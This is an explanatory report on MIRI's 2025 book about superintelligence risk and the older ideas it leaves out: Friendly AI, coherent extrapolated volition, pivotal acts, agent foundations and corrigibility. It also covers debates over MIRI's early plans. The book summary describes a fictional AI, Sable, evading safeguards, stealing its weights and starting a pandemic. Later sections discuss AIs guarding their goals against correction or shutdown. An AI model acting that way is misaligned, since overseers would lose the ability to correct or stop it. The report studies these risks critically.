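# Friendly AI, extrapolated volition, pivotal acts and agent foundations: earlier MIRI ideas missing from its 2025 book

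## The book, the institute behind it and the ideas it leaves out

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds humans, individually and collectively, at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, so governments must halt its development worldwide. MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025) presented it as their first book for a mass market. It became a New York Times bestseller.

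For most of MIRI's existence, its researchers tried to work out how to build a superintelligent AI safely: what it should value, what the first safe one should do about rival projects, and what mathematics the work would need. Very little of that work seems to have reached the book. Some of the older ideas do appear in a large online supplement that MIRI also published, with questions, answers and longer discussions for each chapter.

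### The institute and the authors

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI says its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to see that getting such an AI to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it. The institute took its present name in 2013, and from then until 2018 it concentrated on foundational mathematics and ran workshops for outside researchers. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work, or the field's as a whole, would produce results in time. Since 2023 MIRI has put much of its effort into warning the public and policymakers.

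Between 2006 and 2012 Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. LessWrong, a community blog whose readers still argue over MIRI's ideas, grew out of those posts. Soares joined MIRI in 2014, became executive director the next year and is now president, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk.

### The argument of the book

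The first of the book's three parts, chapters 1 to 6, contains the argument. Kraus (2025) follows it closely in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. Yudkowsky and Soares first claim that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, because some executives of AI companies openly plan to, the profits would be large, AI systems could take over AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. They say little about when this would happen or how abruptly. Collier thinks their case depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, and she counts two sentences about it in the introduction. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not need the jump.

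Engineers make a large language model by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, running a fairly simple optimisation procedure over trillions of words of text, and keeping the numbers that result. They don't write it line by line, as programmers write ordinary software, and no one can tell what behaviour the numbers encode by looking at them. For this reason, the authors call such systems "grown, not crafted" and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into conduct.

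The authors also hold that such systems will come to want things, in a thin sense. A chess engine that guards its queen, lays traps and wins behaves as though it wanted to win, whatever goes on inside it. Training that selects for success selects for this kind of behaviour. But the system may end up pursuing something its trainers did not intend. Evolution, for example, favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream and Doritos.

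The argument that strange goals would lead to extinction needs two further claims. The first is that a superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people, since a future full of flourishing humans is not the most efficient way to achieve whatever it pursues. In chapter 5, as Collier recounts, the authors compare this to people not bothering to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. They then answer objections that humans might be useful to the machine, trade with it or make good pets, or that it might not care enough to kill them. The second claim is that humanity would lose the fight. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, an AI can copy itself in minutes, and it could use science that humans have not yet worked out. The authors compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

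Part II tells a story over three chapters. An AI called Sable gets round its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that training produced), runs a copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. In MIRI's *Resources for Part II*, the authors deny that this is a prediction. They reason that any particular path becomes very unlikely once a storyteller has made a few choices, but that the outcome can still be foreseeable if many paths lead to it. That is a fair defence of using a story, but the case then depends on Part I, because a single story cannot show where the other paths lead. Kraus objects to the choices made in this one, in which Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody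 suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

Part III considers what people might do about the danger. A chapter called "A Cursed Problem" compares alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A probe's defects often show up only after launch. A reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can respond. A security system has to withstand an adversary looking for unusual cases its designers missed, and here the adversary could be the AI itself. In the authors' words, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They reject the current plans for making AI safe, including the hope that AI systems will do the alignment research, and compare the optimists to alchemists. They call instead for a halt, through an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research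 that could lead to superintelligence.

The book's case consists of plain-language premises, analogies and one long illustration, so a reader's confidence in it depends on how well the analogies hold. Kraus finds them informative but inconclusive. He points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and introduce a clever test. His objection has some merit, but the ability to pause training does not by itself restore control, because the engineer still cannot read what the training has produced.

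All of this describes how a machine that nobody understands would go wrong. MIRI's older ideas instead start with a machine whose makers understand what they are building.

### Four older ideas

Friendly AI was MIRI's early name for a self-improving AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. The institute's central question for most of its history was how to build one.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one answer to what a Friendly AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to his theory of Friendliness. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarizes the idea: the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

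A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. MIRI usually uses the phrase more narrowly, for an act in which a group uses a powerful AI, limited to bounded tasks that its operators set, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal agent reasons, decides and changes itself. It includes functional decision theory (FDT), according to which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

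### Where the older ideas turn up

MIRI credits its communications team with assembling the supplement, which has a page for each chapter of the book. In MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, the authors explain that they wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". The supplement covers background and detail that they did not think essential, so if an idea appears only there, they judged that the argument did not need it.

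The authors may argue for an earlier idea in the book, mention it in passing, use it under another name, or keep it for the supplement. Some ideas appear in neither place. This report relies on the authors' statements about the printed book and on reviews that follow its argument closely, not on a search of the full text. "No sign" below means that none of these sources reports the idea, though an endnote could still contain it.

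The Friendly AI problem is central to the book under a newer name, the AI alignment problem. MIRI's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a discussion attached to chapter 11, traces that name to a 2014 paper, which introduced it for what MIRI had called the friendly AI problem and others the control problem. An endnote in chapter 4 gives a little more of the term's history. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that nobody is in a position to attempt to build a Friendly AI, but they have not given up on the plan for good. In MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them, and they imagine researchers with enhanced intelligence, working for years or decades, who might learn to build an aligned superintelligence instead of growing one.

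That page belongs to chapter 13. Its title would make little sense to a reader who had not already seen the suggestion, so the book very probably raises human intelligence augmentation and leaves the case for it to the supplement. MIRI takes the idea seriously enough that another page on the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites biologists, investors and regulators to get in touch.

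The supplement discusses CEV by name. Yudkowsky and Soares bring it up in MIRI's *Aligned to whom?*, which also accompanies chapter 13, and explain it in a long footnote as "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. They would extrapolate the wishes of all living humans because this is the obvious default on which parties who disagree could settle, though they do not claim that it is ideal. They say they mention the proposal partly to show that they are not avoiding the question. For now, though, they consider the subject mostly a distraction. Nobody can reliably put any particular goal into an AI, so arguing about the best goal changes nothing, and talk of what to do with a superintelligence encourages people to see it as a prize and race for it.

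The pivotal act is the hardest of the four ideas to find. No source on the book mentions it, and a web search for the phrase returns no page of the supplement, though this is weak evidence because search engines miss things. The book certainly includes the purpose behind it, which is to stop every project that might build a dangerous superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares give that job to governments acting by treaty. The older version still circulates on LessWrong. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post written after the supplement appeared, some people answer MIRI's pessimism by suggesting that an AI short of full superintelligence might supply enough technology for a pivotal act.

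The supplement presents agent foundations as past work, without using the term. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* recounts MIRI workshops on the puzzle of how to describe an agent that lets its operators switch its goals by pressing a button, and that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. The participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and "nobody came up with a really good idea". MIRI defends such toy problems by comparing them to physics exercises about perfect spheres on frictionless slopes, which students should master before attempting real problems. The supplement's pages on corrigibility, on whose values to load and on human enhancement do not name FDT or any rival decision theory. Only a search of every page could show whether FDT appears elsewhere in the supplement.

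The button puzzle is part of a wider topic called corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist being corrected, changed or shut down. The authors call it one of the deep obstacles to alignment and say that they did not have space for it in the book. The supplement discusses it at length twice, for chapters 5 and 11. In the chapter 5 discussion, they argue that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence, because solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles, and the programmers' safeguards are obstacles too. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints both discussions and recalls a sentence from an earlier draft of the supplement, which attributed MIRI's particularly strong confidence that the problem is hard to technical intuitions its researchers had gained from this work. The post gives only the approximate wording, but if its account is right, some of the certainty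 in the book comes from research that the book does not describe.

| Idea | The book | The online supplement |
|---|---|---|
| The Friendly AI problem | Central, under the name alignment | Old name and its replacement (ch. 11) |
| Building a Friendly AI | Case against any attempt now | Distant hope, for enhanced researchers (ch. 13) |
| CEV | No sign | Name, explanation and advice to set it aside (ch. 13) |
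| Pivotal act | No sign of the term; governments take over its purpose | One search for the phrase, no result |
| Agent foundations | No sign | Button puzzle and workshops, without the label (ch. 11) |
| FDT | No sign | No mention on the three pages most likely to have it; otherwise unknown |
| Corrigibility | No space for it, according to MIRI | Two long discussions (ch. 5 and 11) |
| Human intelligence augmentation | Very probably a mention (ch. 13) | Full case, plus a recruiting page |
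| MIRI's own history | At least an endnote on the word "alignment" (ch. 4) | Recollections of the workshops (ch. 11) |

Soares announced the book in May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, a post on LessWrong, where readers already knew most of these ideas. He described a concise text of about 60,000 words for a broad audience, and said its content would not shock anyone who had read or heard much of what he and Yudkowsky had to say. He thought the wording was new, and that some arguments were in a better form than the two had managed before. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, had read a draft and reported that it succeeded with arguments he had struggled for years to get across.

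One reader of an advance copy, commenting under the post, saw a different benefit in the book. He said that after some twenty years of discussion the material was all "out there somewhere", and that the book put a single story in one place without stopping for too many objections. He hoped that the online discussions would take care of the rest. Collier, who liked the book much less, agrees with Soares about its novelty. She says the story in roughly the first two thirds had already been told in full in mailing lists, white papers and blog posts, most of them from 2005 to 2008.

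## The plan to build a Friendly AI

For at least its first ten years, MIRI's leaders hoped that a small group could design an AI that would keep good goals as it made itself more intelligent. Such an AI would soon be beyond its makers' control, so people's safety would depend on its goals. Researchers later called this kind of AI a Sovereign, because it acts on its own judgment across the world and over the long term, with no operator to defer to. From 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal it should have.

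*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of some 280 pages, was the first long treatment of the idea. Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by what an AI does and left open how it works inside. An AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world is Friendly if it helps humans and does not harm them. Because the definition also covers far more advanced AIs, a designer could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such safety measures might work well at first but would later fail completely. As a precaution, Yudkowsky also assumed that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

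Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could work out what was right rather than obey a fixed list of rules. He imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI controlling the traffic would need the shared aim and could find out for itself which side is safer. Ideally, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and would redesign itself if a later researcher came up with a better philosophy of Friendliness.

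Sceptics' standard objection to this was a story in which someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand that easy judgment, its designers might not need to compromise. But understanding alone would not be enough, because an AI could know exactly what its makers would call unfriendly and have no reason to care.

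### Why the first machine would decide the future

Yudkowsky (2006) made the strategic part of the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that people build on earlier discoveries but have never rewritten the human brain, which makes those discoveries, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that thinks. If that made it better at rewriting itself, it could do so again, and its intelligence might rise extremely fast. It might then soon develop molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things at the scale of molecules, or find some other quick route to physical power.

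From this he derived a "first-mover effect": the future of all life that comes from Earth would depend mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passed some key threshold, such as the point where self-improvement sustains itself. This assumes that an unFriendly AI that passed the threshold first could wipe out humanity, and that a Friendly one could stop hostile AIs from coming into existence or doing harm.

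Yudkowsky also described a more forgiving scenario, in which human institutions can reliably tell Friendly AIs from unFriendly ones and give revocable power only to the Friendly ones. People could then choose their AI allies and would survive some bad choices. He thought a fast rise in AI intelligence could rule this out.

In his 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky measured the duration of the AI's rise in computing steps. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations one after another in a week, and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He expected the rise to look fast to a human observer if it happened at all, but he said the core argument would hold even if the rise took two years, or about 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The argument would presumably fail if the rise were so slow that rivals kept pace.

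If the first superintelligent machine determines what happens afterwards, persuading most developers to be careful achieves little, because a careless project could still finish first. Someone who believes this can try to stop every project or try to finish a safe one first, and in 2001 Yudkowsky preferred the second option. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus. The institute also doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive global treaty, given AI's large benefits and competitive advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares call for such a treaty in their 2025 book.

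### Why its goals had to survive, and why safety came first

Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful AI could edit its own code and remove any constraint. In the 2006 draft he answered that being able to do something is no reason to do it. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. An AI would likewise judge a proposed change to itself by its current goals, so one that wants people to flourish would refuse a change that made it stop wanting this.

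An AI may want to keep its goals and still fail to. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a default case in which researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on balance but may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee the effects of its changes, and it then keeps whatever values it has at that point forever. In the case Yudkowsky wanted, the builders understand their machine deeply, and it never makes a change that could alter its values.

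Ordinary engineering reliability would not be enough for this. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals. The chance that the original goals survive a million changes is about 37 per cent, and the chance that they survive ten million is below one in 20,000. MIRI's researchers therefore looked for mathematical guarantees that an AI could carry through any number of rewrites, and a large part of agent foundations grew out of that search.

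The pill argument also applies to bad goals. A machine with slightly wrong values would protect them as firmly as a Friendly one protects good ones, so its makers would have to get the values right before it could defend them. This is the main reason for designing safety in from the start. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, attributes this advice to Yudkowsky, along with a warning that designers should expect flaws in their own designs. A designer who expects mistakes wants a machine that accepts correction, but a machine that guards its goals has a reason to refuse it. Corrigibility later became a research topic of its own at MIRI because of this conflict.

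Yudkowsky had another reason to start early. According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the 2001 document *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky held that a Friendly AI depends on architecture, content and depth of understanding, and that raw computing power does little to help with these. Programmers who understood less could still build some kind of AI by brute force if they had powerful enough computers. Each advance in hardware would therefore make an AI with unknown goals easier to build, relative to a Friendly one. That prediction has held up fairly well, since the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares in the book came from huge amounts of computation and very little understanding.

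### Who was to build it

In 2025, people on LessWrong argued over whether MIRI had ever meant to build a Friendly AI itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) originally described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" to reduce the risk of extinction. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, had argued with Yudkowsky about the plan since 2004. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the description. After a discussion with Habryka and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, Wei Dai changed the description to a plan to build a "world-altering" Friendly AI and dated the plan to about 2013.

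The institute gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page. This fits with MIRI's current account that its original purpose was to build AI quickly. Until Yudkowsky saw that good values were a separate problem, he had little reason to distinguish building an AI quickly from building it well.

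Yudkowsky was even plainer in a recorded talk. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* transcribed two passages from the video, which was posted online in 2011. Nobody in the discussion knew when he had given the talk. In one passage, Yudkowsky says his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". In the other, he says that the institute also wants to draw attention to the problem and encourage other people to work on it, but that the core of its reasoning is "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He seems to be describing the institute's own plan rather than advising other developers.

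There is less evidence for 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was cutting back its public outreach in favour of mathematics. Taylor found a sentence in his post from that period, "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism", which says that Yudkowsky usually talked about "MIRI in particular — or at least, a functional equivalent" creating the machine. The word "usually" suggests that Muehlhauser was describing Yudkowsky's view, not necessarily a settled policy.

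One commenter also posted a history of MIRI's strategy written by an AI research tool. It cites documents that would help settle the question, though it is not evidence by itself. According to this history, MIRI decided in "MIRI's Strategy for 2013" to put most of its effort into Friendly AI mathematics. That year it also changed its formal mission to making sure that advanced AI turns out well, and it would build one itself only if necessary. The history also cites an October 2013 conversation about strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In that conversation, Yudkowsky supposedly had little interest in influencing some unknown AI project decades later, and preferred to gather a community that would build the AI itself with safety built in. If these descriptions are accurate, MIRI had softened its official wording while its best-known researcher still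 hoped that MIRI or people close to it would build the AI.

Habryka based his objection on about ten years of spending several hours a week with MIRI researchers. Throughout that time, he said, their plan was to make technical progress on alignment, help create a public research field that could contribute, and improve the judgment of people who would make the big decisions about AI. He allowed that MIRI might have had a different plan during four or five years of confidential research, a period he knew less about.

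Taylor answered by citing MIRI's later proposal for a limited AI that would carry out one decisive task. She argued that, even on the mildest reading, MIRI was encouraging other people to consider taking over the world with an aligned AI. MIRI had warned that such an AI would be a continuing temptation to its users, which she took as an admission that they would hold enormous power. She thought it was ambiguous whether MIRI intended to be those users, partly because the secrecy made it hard to tell how much influence MIRI believed it had.

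Habryka saw a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and recommending a course of action to whoever was going to build powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible. He could not rule out that MIRI had also planned to build such a system, but he thought it unlikely and did not want people to treat it as common knowledge.

Much of this disagreement is about dates. Wei Dai was writing about a debate more than twelve years old, and Habryka mostly about the years since. The tax forms and the talk support Wei Dai on the 2000s, and nothing Habryka or Taylor produced settles what MIRI intended after 2013. The rest is about how to describe the plan. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would act for everyone's benefit, and he may have wanted no power for himself. But somebody would have to decide to switch the machine on, and a machine that could stop every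 hostile AI on Earth would have decisive power over the world.

### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai agrees that MIRI gave up on the plan mainly because the technical problem proved hard, but he thinks the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy, and that people had good enough reasons to see this at the time. He therefore rejects defending the plan as a reasonable gamble on the grounds that nobody in the 2000s knew how hard alignment would be and it might have turned out to be easy.

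Wei Dai's complaint about philosophy is that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The phrase recalls a rule among programmers that nobody should invent their own encryption, because an amateur cannot see the flaws in it. Wei Dai thought that Yudkowsky was far too confident that he had solved metaethics, and that he was working to a deadline on questions where most professional philosophers might think him wrong. One commenter asked why philosophers' opinion should count if academic philosophy has bad incentives and makes little progress, but conceded that showing others to be wrong does not show oneself to be right. Wei Dai had once asked Yudkowsky who would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Nobody in the discussion answered this question. It matters most for a Sovereign,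 which would act on its makers' philosophy permanently. Wei Dai said he would press the point less against a limited AI.

He also worried about "illegible" safety problems, meaning ones so obscure that the people in charge would go ahead without noticing them. A small team could hardly find all of these in time, so it could never be confident enough to justify starting the AI. A careful team would therefore never start it, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did start it would be reckless.

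Several people defended the careful team. One described a sensible version of the plan, in which researchers try to solve the problem, use the solution if they find one and otherwise build nothing. Another quoted Carl Shulman, who had argued about fourteen years earlier that a main purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. This commenter thought MIRI had since done more or less what Shulman predicted. The point is fair, but MIRI stopped because its research was not leading to a design that worked. It never faced the situation Wei Dai feared, in which a team has to give up a finished design that nobody can find a fault in.

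Wei Dai supported the worry with an example from cryptography. Researchers have published security proofs that other experts examined, and years later someone has broken the systems because an assumption in the proof was false. Cryptography is also simpler and better understood than alignment, and people who gain from finding errors review its work openly. A defender replied that this argument proves too much, since experts do build systems that are probably secure within stated limits. Dai said he would be more comfortable after thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design for years or decades. MIRI's plan ruled this out because it needed speed and secrecy. Dai's argument is stronger, because engineers can replace a broken encryption system, but a Sovereign with the wrong goals would not let anyone replace it.

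Wei Dai objected on political grounds that a small group would at some point have held the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power had they known. He compared this with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want no superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. One commenter agreed that all of this was bad but argued that nobody could avoid it, and described the reply as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocate. The commenter argued that someone will eventually build superintelligence, and that a large public project, like a CERN for AI, would also have to improvise its metaethics, miss hidden problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. The commenter added that if such a project waited for the world to agree, somebody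 else would finish first.

Another participant thought nobody should build such a machine, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Wei Dai replied that people tend to think themselves careful and others reckless. He might have forgiven MIRI more easily if it had said at the time that no one should build the machine, but he could not recall it saying so. One weakness of this defence is that any developer can justify building by pointing to worse developers, and the more of them reason this way, the more certain it becomes that someone will build.

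The charge that the plan encouraged rivals has the weakest support. Wei Dai says the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money. He cites Shane Legg, who came across the idea of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. The commenter who played devil's advocate pointed out that this shows the effect of publicity and introductions. MIRI could have tried to build a Friendly AI without either, and Yudkowsky could have given talks without trying to build anything. The same commenter doubted that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, ever saw MIRI as a competitor. Another participant asked for examples of MIRI's plan itself drawing others into the race, but nobody in the discussion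 gave any.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that Wei Dai could not refute the case for the plan by listing its faults. Byrnes had always taken that case to be that the plan was very bad and every other plan was even worse, so he thought Wei Dai would have to compare it with an alternative.

Years earlier, Wei Dai had suggested investing in known methods, such as cloning or embryo selection, that could produce many more people of exceptional intelligence. He also suggested trying to delay serious AI work until these people had grown up and could take on the problem. The devil's advocate objected that most geniuses alive today do not work on Friendly AI, and that those who work on AI have done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI. More geniuses might therefore bring dangerous AI sooner. Wei Dai's proposal includes a delay to prevent this, so its value depends on how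 likely that delay is.

Yudkowsky had also considered human enhancement, in a paper that Wei Dai quoted at the time. He wrote that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that if a better technique turned up, "I may switch jobs." Some of Wei Dai's critics cited this to show that Yudkowsky had been less sure of the plan than Wei Dai claimed. But Wei Dai recalled that a colleague, Justin Shovelain, had circulated a paper in favour of enhancing humans first, and that most of its roughly two dozen readers largely agreed. Wei Dai suspects that the idea faded because Yudkowsky insisted on building Friendly AI directly, though he admits he has no direct evidence.

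Yudkowsky and Soares now propose a halt to AI development and the enhancement of human researchers, which is much closer to Wei Dai's old proposal than to MIRI's old plan. Their position also has to pass Byrnes's test. As he understands Yudkowsky's present view, a halt could give people perhaps a decade or two, and they would still need a plan for what comes after it.

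## Coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a superintelligence

MIRI's old plan needed a goal for a machine that nobody could correct afterwards. When Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, he thought choosing this goal was harder, at least in theory, than keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, but easier than making sure the AI had the goal its designers intended. An AI that had learned to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system in tiny smiling faces. CEV does not address that danger, because it only describes what goal designers should choose if they can give the AI the goal they intend.

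### Why a list of values would fail

People who thought about AI morality in the early 2000s tended to suggest short lists of rules, which Yudkowsky mocked as the "Four Great Moral Principles" or Ten Commandments. To show what such a list leaves out, he imagined writing everything a person values as a sum:

U(x) = U<sub>1</sub>(x) + U<sub>2</sub>(x) + U<sub>3</sub>(x) + …

Here x is a possible outcome, and each term measures how well x satisfies one human drive. Humans have hundreds of drives, and Yudkowsky's illustration uses 245. A programmer who wrote ten rules would at best give the AI rough copies of ten terms, V<sub>1</sub> to V<sub>10</sub>. Wherever V<sub>1</sub> differed from U<sub>1</sub>, the AI would do things people disliked, and it would ignore U<sub>11</sub> to U<sub>245</sub>. It might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky expected real lists to do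 even worse, because a moral rule makes sense to a human student who already has the emotions behind it, while an AI would receive only the rule.

Even a complete list would make one generation's opinions permanent. Arbital's editors, including Yudkowsky, later gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. People today could be just as wrong about something. Yudkowsky complained that nobody who proposed a list had planned for mistakes in it. He wanted the AI to work out its aims from human minds instead, because they contain both people's values and their ability to see that some of those values are bad.

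### Extrapolating one person's wishes

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. An AI extrapolates his volition by working out what he would choose if he were different in certain ways.

The diamond example illustrates what Fred would want if he *knew more*. If he *thought faster*, he might drop an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks in favor of a simpler one that would otherwise take him another week to think of. Yudkowsky used "thought faster" to include thinking better.

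People would also be *more the people they wished they were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

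Finally, the AI would extrapolate what people would want if they had *grown up farther together*. People don't develop in isolation, so the AI must also predict how they would influence one another. It could leave out influences they would think worthless, such as the most addictive trash television.

Yudkowsky pictured an AI that would use a detailed model of each person's mind to predict the effect of giving that person new knowledge, a year to think and perhaps fifty years to grow up. The AI could estimate the result, as it would any other fact, without carrying out the whole process. People would also have a say in the method. For example, if Fred wanted some desire left out of his own extrapolation, the AI would settle that before extrapolating his other desires.

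An extrapolation can be unreliable in several ways, and Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures, which he expected to replace with better ones:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. The AI may be able to say only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he did not.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

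Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. A politician who claims to serve Fred's true wishes while Fred protests should not be trusted, because people are bad at extrapolating what others want and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought an AI would need different precautions, such as acting only where many people's volitions agreed.

### Combining many people's wishes

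In Yudkowsky's sense, a wish is coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly support it, with little spread or muddle and without strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky later clarified that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree and keep acceptable options open elsewhere, not that the wishes will agree.

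The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, the young AI would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

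Yudkowsky gave no formula for this, so the people, numbers and scoring rule in this example are invented. Five villagers live on an island with an AI that could do three things for them. Each cell in the table lists, in order, a villager's present wish, the strength of their extrapolated wish from −10 to +10, and the AI's confidence in that extrapolated wish. For each possible action, the AI multiplies strength by confidence for each villager and adds up the results. It takes the action if the total is +30 or more, refuses if it is −10 or less, and otherwise lets the villagers decide.

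| Villager | Treat the well | Drain the marsh | Move to the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes; +10 at 90% | Yes; +2 at 50% | Yes; +8 at 50% |
| Ben | Yes; +10 at 90% | Yes; +2 at 50% | No; −6 at 50% |
| Chloe | Yes; +10 at 90% | Yes; +2 at 50% | No; +4 at 50% |
| Dev | No; +10 at 80% | Yes; −10 at 90% | Yes; −4 at 50% |
| Esi | No; +5 at 80% | No; −10 at 90% | Unsure; +2 at 50% |
| Total | +39: do it | −15: refuse | +2: leave open |

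Dev and Esi oppose treating the well because they think the medicine is poison. They would change their minds if they understood the parasite in the water, so the AI treats the well. Dev wants to drain the marsh because he does not know that his family's graves are in it. If he knew, he and Esi would object far more strongly than the other three would approve, so the AI refuses to drain it. The villagers' wishes about the mainland are too uncertain to combine into a decision, so the AI does not intervene there.

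The marsh is the uncomfortable case because four of the five villagers want to drain it today, and three still would after extrapolation. A strict reading of Yudkowsky's preference for vetoes would even let the AI stop them from draining it themselves. If the programmers had set the bar for refusal at −20, the AI would have left the marsh alone and the villagers could have drained it the next morning. Each of these results follows from a choice somebody made before the AI considered anyone's wishes.

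### A starting point that people could replace

Yudkowsky's partial answer was to make CEV an "initial dynamic", a procedure that would run first and find out what procedure people wanted in its place. The programmers' definition of volition had to be good enough to find a better one. Based on people's extrapolated wishes, the replacement might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down.

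He revised part of the scheme within two days. He thought that if every change to the rules required a compromise, people could hardly ever agree to stop compromising, and the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to improve. So he demoted the rules about how much agreement each action needs, and wanted the whole procedure to be open to rewriting if agreement was strong enough. He left both versions in the paper and warned that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

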